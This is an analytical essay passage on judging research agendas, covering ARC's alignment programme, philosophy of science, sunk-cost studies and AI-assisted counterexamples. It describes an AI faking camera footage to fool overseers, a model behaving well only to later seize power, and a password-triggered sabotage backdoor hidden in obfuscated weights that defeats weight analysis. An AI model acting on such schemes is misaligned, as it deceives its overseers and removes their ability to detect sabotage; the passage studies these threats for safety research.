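One defender of the plan answered in 2025 that ordinary training already solves a problem like this. Developers don't specify which facts a language model should memorize and which it should derive from a general rule. Training settles this by reducing the model's errors, and a good scoring rule for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi replied that training produces useful predictions this way but does not get rid of scheming. The search for explanations has to expose scheming reliably, even when doing so doesn't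 make the explanation simpler or more accurate.

An ARC researcher argued more modestly that a formal framework for convincingly explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's particular plans for it didn't work out. Matolcsi replied that even this framework would have to deal with empirical regularities. On reflection, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. ARC still preferred to work out explanations first, since the problem of empirical regularities should then become more concrete.

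The 2026 reply makes a larger change. Its author appears to be Christiano, since they mention being "back at ARC". ARC had previously imagined treating some facts about a computation as unexplained, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything inside a purely computational system, and to learn from observation only facts about where the data comes from. An explanation of a chess program should predict how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning more accurately than playing out a set of games would.

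The reply also says that the search no longer has to divide its effort among different things to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. The explanation leaves out unimportant details, which the estimator works on for as long as its budget allows.

This answers only part of Matolcsi's objection, because someone still has to decide which facts about the outside world the explanation may assume. Christiano admits this and proposes preferring the simplest facts from which the network's performance follows. That preference would allow "Obama follows Barack", which is simple, and should rule out "This model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model. The idea is reasonable, but preferring simplicity also sounded like a reasonable way to choose the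 honest reporter until ARC thought of a case in which the dishonest one was simpler. Christiano thinks ARC could test the new version fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

ARC has therefore adopted a more demanding goal than it had in 2025, whereas cryptographers got past the impossibility of the virtual black box by settling for a weaker one. Christiano says the change makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. He thinks it puts more of the difficulty in the early steps and makes the later ones more plausible. The new claim is also easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a behaviour by calling it a brute fact. But ARC has yet to show that the new plan works on a trained network.

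The reply makes a partial concession about explanations that rely on goals. ARC does not promise that an AI built by another AI will be aligned. It hopes to align systems of the current kind and give them the same methods it would give human researchers.

### The stalled work on anomaly detection

ARC has made the least progress on the final check in its earlier plan, which is whether a behaviour happened for the usual reason. In an example from Matolcsi, a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal a diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but in a way that never occurred in training. A detector that raises the alarm whenever a thief brings a new kind of drill would be useless, but one that allows robot swarms may also allow fake footage of the diamond. And if an AI has always behaved well in order to gain power, betraying its users to gain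 power could also count as acting for its usual reason.

ARC had one idea for telling the cases apart, which was to delete half of the AI's actions and predict what the cameras would then show. If the AI was guarding the diamond honestly, the thief might steal it, but the cameras would still agree with each other. If the AI was faking the footage, one camera might show a diamond while another showed an empty vault. Matolcsi points out that this fails when the thief attacks the cameras. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions would leave some cameras undefended, so they would disagree and the AI would look like it was faking the footage. When he left, ARC had no solution to this problem.

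Winer writes in 2026 that nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) into a precise conjecture, and that "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside for now. Anomaly detection was one of the two steps on which ARC had once expected significant progress within six months.

Postponing the check makes sense if ARC cannot find explanations in the first place, which is the reason Christiano gives. ARC also thinks good estimates alone would help a lot. Developers could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should rise sharply when a model tries to seize control. This would not catch a model that could also fool the investigators, and fooling the observers was the original problem with the vault.

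### A password hidden in the weights

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which makes equally long programs with the same behaviour look alike, poses a different threat to the agenda. Winer writes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, the usual kinds of mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. A standard cryptographic argument shows why. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns k random bits into 2k bits, and compare three programs of the same length:

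1. A harmless program does its job on every input.
2. A second program does the same job, but commits sabotage if the input contains a string x with G(x) = y. Here y is a random string of 2k bits. G can produce at most 2ᵏ of the 2²ᵏ possible strings, so almost certainly no such x exists, and the program behaves exactly like the harmless one.
3. A third program is identical except that its author chose a secret password s and set y = G(s). It commits sabotage whenever someone enters s.

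After scrambling with iO, the harmless program looks like the one with a random y, because they compute the same function. The program with a random y looks like the one with the password, because nobody can efficiently tell an output of G from a random string. So no efficient analysis of the scrambled code can distinguish the harmless program from the dangerous one. A neural network can carry out the same computation, so the argument applies to its weights too. Testing random inputs doesn't help either, since hardly any of them contain the password.

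ARC responds by watching the training process and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. In the example, anyone who saw the author choose the password s would know how to trigger the sabotage. The password is a very short explanation of the dangerous program, but it is hard to find afterwards. The counterexample therefore rules out methods that analyse only the finished weights, but not "train and explain".

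Watching training has its own drawbacks. Matolcsi thought the plan could fail if ARC finished its method and took it to a company still building on a model from 2024, unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch. "Train and explain" also says only that a suitable explaining program exists for each way of training, not that anyone could write one. If an outsider had planted a scrambled program in the training data, an observer might see it enter the weights and still not know the password.

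### The odds and the warning sign

Matolcsi reports that ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he puts it at about zero. He compares the agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic from both ends, with one team studying tiny networks and another discussing how to use explanations that nobody knew how to write. He still thinks the work might produce a useful technique by accident, and he credits ARC for having a plan at all.

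Christiano estimated in 2026 that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He also thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's approach as the best single backup. By his estimate, the next few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

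Both sides' figures are personal judgments, and ARC's come from people who chose to work there. ARC has been more specific about what would count against it. Christiano thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Winer suggests looking at the step from noticing structure in a model to using it in an estimate. When Winer wrote, ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. Winer thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

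## Which signs separated progress from patching

Cryptographers kept repairing both knapsack codes and program obfuscation after repeated attacks, but only obfuscation succeeded. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how to tell such cases apart while the repairs are still going on. The best-known proposals come from Imre Lakatos, who studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples before turning to scientists.

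### Repairing a theorem

Lakatos's main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. In a classroom dialogue by Lakatos, a student objects with a cube that has a cube-shaped hollow inside. Counting both surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

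*Proofs and Refutations*, as the dialogue is called, contains six responses to counterexamples, according to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013). One is to give up the theorem. Three others are especially relevant to research agendas:

- Monster-barring: define the counterexample away, for instance by saying that a hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron.
- Exception-barring: accept the counterexample and restrict the theorem, for instance to solids without hollows or tunnels.
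- Lemma-incorporation: find the step of the proof that fails, and make that step a condition of the theorem. Removing one face of the hollow cube doesn't allow anyone to stretch the rest flat, because the inner surface is separate.

Restricting the theorem can exclude solids for which the formula holds. Excluding every solid with a tunnel would rule out a picture frame, which breaks the formula because 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. But it would also rule out a cube with a square hole drilled through it, leaving two ring-shaped faces, and there the formula holds because 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Enough restrictions would reduce the theorem to the tautology that the formula is true of the solids for which it is true. Finding the faulty step is better because it explains the failure.

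Lakatos also noticed that a counterexample can contradict an argument's conclusion without contradicting any stated premise, in which case the argument must have a hidden premise. Barak's zero-knowledge protocol exposed one such premise, that a simulator can only run the verifier's program.

The random oracle method shows the danger of monster-barring, which means dismissing a counterexample as not a genuine case. The feature that made the 1998 signature scheme look contrived later became normal in commercial proof systems.

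### Predicting and absorbing

Lakatos judged whole scientific research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He thought every programme had unanswered counterexamples. For example, if the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838, long after they had accepted the theory on other grounds.

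According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos called a programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. Newton's theory did this when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet decades ahead. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Its supporters then spend their time explaining away results they had not expected.

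Cryptographers and complexity theorists rarely predict facts of this kind, so an earlier idea of Lakatos's suits them better. Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories, solved many smaller problems on the way, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. In the extreme case, researchers work only on problems they created while trying to solve the original one.

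Obfuscation research looked uncomfortably like this in 2017. Researchers were trying to lower the degree of multilinear maps, a problem that arose only because their own constructions needed such maps. But they knew that reaching degree 2 would solve the original problem, whereas Carnap's work, as Lakatos described it, was drifting further from its original aim.

### Why not wait a little longer?

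Paul Feyerabend objected that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. Lakatos's standards can therefore guide decisions only if they include a time limit. But Feyerabend's question in *Consolations for the Specialist* applies to any limit: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

A research programme judged to be degenerating can later overtake its rival. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported that later generations had scored far higher than earlier generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain those gains, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

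Lakatos answered Feyerabend that philosophers could appraise a research programme but should not advise scientists or funders on what to do about it. Scientists could continue with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest anyone, and considers Feyerabend's objection still unanswered. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) criticizes a defender of MOND, an alternative to dark matter, for relying on Lakatos, because Lakatos's method expressly gives no advice about which theories are promising.

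Feyerabend is right that no general rule sets how long researchers should wait for an answer to a counterexample, but the kind of repair they are making is still some evidence of whether to continue.

### Promise without a track record

In 1977, Larry Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but could reasonably pursue the one solving new problems fastest. For example, when John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, it had serious difficulties, and the rival theory of chemical affinities had a century of successes. But Dalton's theory predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions, which led chemists to do much productive work measuring atomic weights.

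*Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) raises several objections to this rule. A new idea has no track record, so the rule cannot explain why anyone starts working on it. An idea may not keep advancing at its past speed. The result also depends on the period chosen. Particle physics has found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, but it looks very successful over a century. And a neglected idea may advance slowly only because few people work on it.

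Following the rule would also have been a mistake in cryptography, where homomorphic encryption progressed very slowly until just before Gentry's solution. Patches can come quickly, as they did for knapsack codes and Swart's linear programs, so anyone who judged projects by counting answered objections would have preferred the wrong ones.

Later philosophers looked for signs that do not depend on how fast a theory has progressed so far. Laurie Anne Whitt added features that a theory has from the start, such as a detailed analogy with a well-understood subject and a good strategy for experiments. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer ask how much a theory could explain if someone developed it, and whether it comes with a method for working through its known problems. Will Fleisher points out that such features can be good reasons to investigate a theory without being evidence that it is true.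 For example, being easy to test is a reason to test a theory, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to pass.

Eli Lichtenstein's account of Copernicus most closely matches the choice between patching and starting again. Copernicus had no complete system to compare with Ptolemy's. He judged that further changes within Ptolemy's system were unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that a fundamental change might do better.

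*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) weighs a project's expected gains in knowledge against its costs. Nobody can reliably quantify either for basic research, but the comparison still works when two projects differ in only one of them. This approach also explains the appeal of what physicists call a no-lose argument, such as the one that the Large Hadron Collider would teach them something important whether or not it found the Higgs boson. Theoretical work has some of the same advantage when researchers also try to prove their goal impossible, as Lynch did and as Christiano's method allows.

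### The cases side by side

In this table, "before" means researchers could see the sign before the outcome in the first column. "After" means the sign appeared with the outcome or later, and a dash means there was no clear sign.

| Case and outcome | Shrinking measurable gap | Named assumption to drop | Results useful elsewhere | Fix stops a class of attacks or failures | One attack defeats successive patches | Lower bound keeps widening |
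|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (iO), built in 2020 | Before, then stalled | Before | Before, if iO existed | After | Before | Before, for one ingredient |
| Interactive proofs for coNP, found in 1989 | – | Before | After | – | – | – |
| Zero knowledge using the verifier's code, found in 2001 | – | Before | After | – | – | – |
| Tree evaluation in little memory, found in 2020 | After | Before | After | – | – | – |
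| Public-key encryption, found in 1973 and again in 1977 | – | Before | After | – | – | After, for Merkle's puzzles |
| Homomorphic encryption, built in 2009 | Barely | Before | After | After | – | – |
| Knapsack codes, main versions broken by 1984 | – | – | After | – | Before | After |
| Small linear programs for tours, ruled out in 2011 | – | Before | – | – | Before | After |
| Random oracle method, new attack in 2025 | – | Before | – | After, in part | Before | – |

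The most common early sign was an assumption that someone could try to drop. Researchers could see such an assumption in eight of the nine cases, but only six of those eight were successes. For small linear programs, the assumption was symmetry. Researchers found in 2010 that dropping it helped with a related problem, but a year later they found that it did not help with the travelling salesman problem. Researchers can use a named assumption to decide where to look, but it is little help in predicting what they will find.

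An attack that defeats one patch after another is a more useful warning, though it also appeared in obfuscation. The attacks hit different parts of the two approaches. In obfuscation, attackers kept breaking multilinear maps, which cryptographers could replace without losing their theorems about how to build iO from them. With knapsacks, they broke the use of modular multiplication to disguise an easy list. The whole approach depended on that disguise, so there was nothing left to build on.

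A shrinking gap would be ideal for deciding whether to continue, but most of the successes had no measurable one. For obfuscation, the gap stopped shrinking at degree 3, about three years before the solution. Gentry's count of decryption levels was an excellent measure, but it became available only with the solution.

Fixes that stop a whole class of attacks mostly arrived with the solution, so nobody could have used them to predict it. They are still useful for judging a single patch when someone proposes it. For example, a reader in 2008 had good reason to trust the lattice signatures that came with a proof more than NTRUSign with random shifts added.

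Lower bounds were hard to interpret when they first appeared. The proofs that certain pseudorandom generators cannot exist ruled out particular routes to iO, but the eventual construction used a different kind of generator. For linear programs, the bound that removed the symmetry condition settled the question. The significance of a new bound depends on whether it rules out an ingredient or the goal itself.

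Useful by-products are even weaker evidence of whether an approach will succeed. Knapsack codes led to important work on lattices because the way they failed was instructive.

Two questions therefore seem more helpful than counting signs. Does the attack hit something researchers could replace? And have they stated a condition that would solve the original problem if they met it? For obfuscation in 2017, the answer to both was yes. The answer to both was also yes for small asymmetric linear programs until 2011, so yes answers justify more research but don't guarantee that it will succeed.

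### Missing failures and expert beliefs

Six of the nine cases are successes, which reflects people's tendency to write histories about successes. A sign is evidence of success only if it is more common among successes than among failures, and this is hard to check because most failed projects leave little trace. Suppose one agenda in ten succeeds, and 80% of the successful ones showed a sign early on. If 20% of the failures also showed it, seeing the sign raises the chance of success from 10% to about 31%. If 80% of the failures showed it, the chance stays at 10%. Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the truth when the sign is that researchers can name an assumption to drop.

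Some failures do leave records. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *P versus NP*, someone collected 116 purported solutions to that problem from 1986 to 2016, of which 61 claimed that P equals NP and 49 that it does not. The problem is still open. Many of the people who proposed these solutions presumably thought they had a promising sketch and an answer to each objection.

Memories of how hopeless a problem seemed are also weak evidence. Barak's account of worrying that iO was a mirage and Williams's remark about what theorists had believed both came after the breakthroughs. Predictions written beforehand are better evidence. Fortnow and Sipser published their conjecture about interactive proofs in 1988, a year before others refuted it, and Barak and colleagues wrote in 2001 that they had very little hope for iO.

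William Gasarch's polls are the best record of what theorists believed in advance. Gasarch (2002) collected answers from 100 people, and 61% thought that P differs from NP. That share rose to 83% in the 2012 poll and 88% in the third poll, published in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). Part of the rise may come from the format, since 22% said they did not know in the first poll, while the third used an online form that pushed people towards a yes or a no.

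The answer also depends on who is asked. In a 2019 poll, 98% of respondents known to have thought seriously about P versus NP believed that randomness gives efficient algorithms no essential extra power (P = BPP), compared with 60% of the other respondents.

Gasarch's polls record beliefs without scoring them, but a few of those beliefs can now be checked. In the first poll, 17 of the 79 people who answered the question about when P versus NP would be resolved named a date before 2020, and all 17 were wrong. In the third, Paul Beame remarked that theorists had "a lot riding on" the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, that it could plausibly be false even if P differs from NP, and that Gasarch should ask about it next time. AI companies refuted the hypothesis in 2026. That year they also proved that VP differs from VNP, as most theorists had expected, but with a different approach from the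 one many had been working on.

These examples are too few and too hand-picked to give an error rate. Lynch estimated that her own intuitions about possibility were wrong about half the time, but that rate comes from one person in one field. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, doubted that anyone can give decent probabilities for events that depend on new knowledge.

Studies of peer review support the same conclusion. Fischer reports Jamie Shaw's finding that reviewers' scores predict the success of research to some degree over less than five years, but not over longer periods. Shaw concludes that choosing between long-term projects is a matter of taste, which goes too far because some proposals already face an attack that covers every version of them. Reviewers in 1984, for example, did not need to forecast long-term success to give another knapsack disguise a low score.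 But Shaw's finding is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about which of two unbroken agendas will succeed.

### Debate and ARC

All these signs are harder to read in alignment. Cryptographers can run an attack and see whether it recovers the key, but alignment researchers may disagree about whether a failure story is a real counterexample, or whether a new proposal answers it.

With that caution, AI debate has made more progress so far than the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme. Its newer protocols stop a whole class of dishonest arguments, and researchers have stated an exact condition, low sensitivity, under which honest arguments win. But honest arguments that depend on every step have lost under both newer protocols, and the lower bound shows that better rules alone won't fix this. The remaining option is to drop the assumption that a protocol can use human judgment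 only as a black box, but nobody has shown that human judgment has a structure that would help. ARC has been willing to replace parts that failed. When it became clear that someone could hide a password in finished weights, its answer was to watch the training as well. It also has a measurable target, which is to match random sampling. But its successes are mostly on random networks, which it studies as a step towards explaining trained ones, so Lakatos's worry about Carnap applies. A full explanation of even one of the tiny trained AlgoZoo networks would answer that worry better than further gains on random networks.

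## Deciding how long to continue

Signs of progress seldom settle whether an agenda should continue, so researchers have to decide without knowing how it will turn out. Many have already worked on it for years. Treating time or money they have spent and can't recover as a reason to spend more would be the sunk cost fallacy.

Suppose further work costs c and has a probability p of producing something worth V. It is worth doing when

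pV > c.

Past spending does not appear in the formula. It can still affect the decision indirectly, because earlier work may have changed p or c.

### Season tickets and an unwanted plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, looked for the sunk cost error among people buying season tickets at a university theatre. The ticket seller charged the first 60 buyers $15, $13 or $8, in random order. Arkes and Blumer excluded six who had come as couples. Once the others had their tickets, the price should not have affected how many they used. But over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people and the early difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, so this is weak evidence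 by itself.

Another of their experiments is closer to a research decision. Students imagined running a company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining $1 million. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using $1 million to develop such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. In a further test, students in the first situation also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success, 41% compared with 34% in the second.

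The comparison isn't perfect, because a million dollars finishes a $10 million plane in one version and has to pay for a whole plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But that change made the remaining cost ten times as high as for the nearly finished plane.

Later studies mostly confirm the effect, though its size varies widely. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 measurements. In decisions about whether to continue a project, a sunk cost increased people's inclination to continue by 0.44 standard deviations on average, which means a typical person with a sunk cost was more inclined to continue than about two-thirds of people without one. The effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, and training in economics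 did not clearly reduce it. Some studies found little or no effect. In one treasure-hunt game, most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment with real money. In it, 268 people earned a 10% chance of winning $10 by counting letters in blocks of Latin words. They could then swap it for a 20% chance at no cost, yet 23% refused. Among 197 others who had received the 10% chance for free, only 7% refused. Simply owning the 10% chance therefore explains about a third of the refusals in the first group, and the work of earning it seems to explain the rest.

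Attempts to repeat older experiments have given more modest results. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) tested three scenarios from 1996 on 659 people and found that they avoided choices that looked wasteful in two of the three, with smaller effects than in the original. Researchers mostly invest time, and a 2001 study had suggested that people ignore sunk time more easily than sunk money. *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker* (Chambers, 2023) reports that a replication of that study found only mixed support. Christopher Olivola, who reviewed the replication, added that people are also swayed by time that others have invested. Replacing an agenda's founders may therefore not remove the bias.

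### When past work is a reason to continue

Past work can reduce the effort that further work takes. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison, when his lamp factory was running below capacity, raised its output by 25% for 2% more in production costs. He sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost of making a lamp and still made money. He was right to use the factory because it lowered the cost of making more lamps, regardless of what he had paid for the factory.

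Past work can also make further work more rewarding. Ronayne and colleagues give the example of someone who has practised the violin for years and now enjoys playing more than a beginner would. They do not count this as a sunk cost effect, because the practice made playing more valuable to that person.

Researchers build up skills, tools and information as they work on an agenda, but these may be more useful on a different problem. For example, what cryptographers learned from breaking knapsack codes was no reason to design another knapsack code. To check whether to continue, a team can imagine that it has just inherited the project's notes, software and trained staff from another team. If it would then choose a different problem, it should probably switch.

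Failed attempts can also be evidence for either continuing or stopping. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone waiting for a bus. After a long wait, the next bus should be close, so it can be sensible to keep waiting. But a long wait also makes it more likely that the service has stopped.

### Ten places to look

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution. If there is one, it lies in exactly one of ten approaches, each equally likely. This gives 20 equally likely cases. In ten of them no solution exists, and in each of the other ten a different approach works. The first approach therefore has a 5% chance of working.

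Five approaches then fail, which eliminates five cases and leaves 15. A solution exists in five of those, so the chance that there is one has fallen to 1/3. But the next approach works in one case out of 15, so its chance has risen to about 6.7%. After k failures, the two chances are

(10 − k)/(20 − k) and 1/(20 − k).

Someone can therefore become more pessimistic about the problem and still have a better reason to try the next approach. If the first approach was worth the effort, so is every other approach on the list, as long as the effort required and the benefits stay the same.

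This depends on each failure eliminating a separate possibility. The approaches may instead be ten versions of one idea. Suppose the idea is sound with probability 1/2, and each version of a sound idea has an independent 10% chance of working. The first attempt again has a 5% chance of success. But the failures are now correlated, because every version fails if the idea is unsound, and each failure makes it more likely that the idea is unsound.

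| Failures so far | Separate approaches: a solution exists | Separate approaches: the next one works | Versions of one idea: the idea is sound | Versions of one idea: the next one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% | 28% | 2.8% |

If a solution is worth 25 times the effort of an attempt, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 4%. The researcher should try every approach on the list if the approaches are separate, but should stop after the fourth failure if they are versions of one idea, even though that idea still has about a 40% chance of being sound.

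A single argument can also eliminate several approaches. If an attack defeats nine of the ten separate approaches, the last one has a 1 in 11 chance of working and deserves more attention than before, while the other nine deserve none. In 1984, cryptographers had no such surviving version of the disguised knapsack left to try.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of approaches. Suppose that a solution, if one exists, is equally likely to come from one of the ten listed approaches or from one nobody has thought of. After five failures, the chance that a solution exists is still about 43%, but the next approach on the list has only a 2.9% chance of working. Looking for a new kind of approach is then probably a better use of time than finishing the list. Gentry's bootstrapping was a new kind of approach.

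A long list of untried approaches is less valuable when there is a deadline. If five of the separate approaches have failed and there is time to try only two more, the chance of success is 2 in 15, or about 13%, even though the chance that a solution exists is 1/3. Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC already accounts for a deadline, because it counts only success before AI makes the work obsolete. A near deadline also favours work whose partial results would be useful, since the full solution may come too late.

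Even when the original approach is still worth trying, a rival may be worth trying first. If the rival has a 10% chance of success and takes the same effort per attempt, a researcher should try it before returning to the list, where the next approach has a 6.7% chance. If the rival takes twice as much effort, it offers only 5% per unit of effort, and the researcher should try the next approach on the list first. Researchers can return to an approach they put aside, provided somebody keeps the notes.

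### Keeping a few people on an unlikely idea

The best choice for one researcher may not be best for a whole field. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that if every scientist works on the most promising method, nobody will be working on alternatives that might succeed if it fails.

For example, suppose ten researchers can choose between a favourite idea with a 50% chance of being sound and an unlikely one with a 10% chance. If an idea is sound, each researcher working on it has an independent 50% chance of making it succeed. If all ten work on the favourite, the chance that someone succeeds is just under 50%. The tenth person adds only about 0.05 percentage points, while the first person on the unlikely idea would give it a 5% chance of success. Moving three people to the unlikely idea raises the overall chance of success to 54%, although nobody has become more optimistic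 about that idea.

The gain depends on the two ideas failing for different reasons, so three people working on another version of the favourite would add much less. Kitcher also noticed that ambition can help, because someone who wants credit for a discovery may prefer a method that is less likely to succeed but has fewer people working on it.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how groups give up on a good idea too early. In his model, researchers repeatedly test whichever of two methods they think is better and share their results. If everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups were more reliable, though slower, when members saw fewer of each other's results or began with stubborn opinions. Groups with both features stayed divided for too long.

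Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of Zollman's models, where the better method is hard to identify. Alignment may be such a case, but secrecy would also hide counterexamples from the people who need them. Funding a few independent groups is a safer way to keep researchers working on several ideas.

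Some people may stay with an unlikely idea only because they overvalue their past work. A field can benefit from their stubbornness, but it should limit how many people and how much money it commits to their ideas.

### Cheap searches for counterexamples

AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to search for both solutions and counterexamples. In the example with versions of one idea, the researcher stopped after four failures because the next attempt had less than a 4% chance of success. If AI cuts the effort per attempt to a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and the researcher should stop only after 31 failures. This assumes that the attempts fail as independently as before, which may not hold when the same model makes all of them.

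Two results from 2026 show what such searches can do. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to move the points of a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes the space near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map could always undo such a map.

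People had considerable evidence for the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* mentions proofs of special cases and computer checks in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had published proofs that turned out to contain errors.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it as the map from (x, y, z) to

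f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, f₃ at the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in higher dimensions, because the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

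Anyone who knows some algebra could check the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it by computer within a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Understanding it took a little longer. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) reports that other mathematicians had an infinite family of similar maps the next day and a geometric explanation by 23 July.

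The conjecture's 87 years of survival had been weaker evidence than they seemed. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows that someone could have found the map with ordinary algebra. If a polynomial map can be undone by another, none of its components factors into simpler polynomials. He therefore started with a third component that does factor,

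x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z),

and looked for two others that would make the determinant constant. By making the simplest choice at each step, he reduced the problem to the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. Its solution, λ = −2/3, gives Alpöge's map apart from a rescaling. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985. But he found this route after seeing the answer, and a former student had pointed out to him that its third component factors. The search would have been much harder without that hint.

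The cryptographic result concerned a newer claim. Six researchers had proposed the low-norm Nullstellensatz hypothesis as a basis for very short proofs that computers can check quickly. It is about writing one polynomial in terms of others. For example, xy − 1 is zero whenever x − 1 and y − 1 are both zero, and

xy − 1 = y(x − 1) + 1(y − 1).

The multipliers here, y and 1, are small. The hypothesis was that, for a particular set of constraints, the total size of the multipliers' coefficients need be at most polynomially larger than that of the original polynomial's coefficients. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) proved that it sometimes has to be exponentially larger. The core idea of the proof came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Jin checked and reorganized it.

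Three days after Jin submitted the result, one of the six submitted more counterexamples. *Counterexamples to the Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis* (Lombardi, 2026) also refuted some more general versions that would have served the same purpose. This showed that several natural repairs would fail, before anyone had spent years on them. It did not rule out short proofs built another way.

### What surviving a search is worth

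Surviving a search is stronger evidence for a claim when the search was more likely to find a counterexample if one existed. Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true. If people's searches had only a 10% chance of finding an existing counterexample, survival raises the probability that the claim is true to about 53%. If an AI search had a 90% chance, survival raises it to about 91%. Surviving a week of strong searching can therefore be better evidence than surviving decades in which few people looked carefully.

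Nobody knows these detection rates for current AI systems. Publicized successes don't show how many false claims the same systems failed to refute. Researchers could estimate the rates by testing a system on false claims whose counterexamples it has not seen, ideally claims similar to the one they care about. Repeated runs of the same model are also not independent searches, because every run may miss the same idea.

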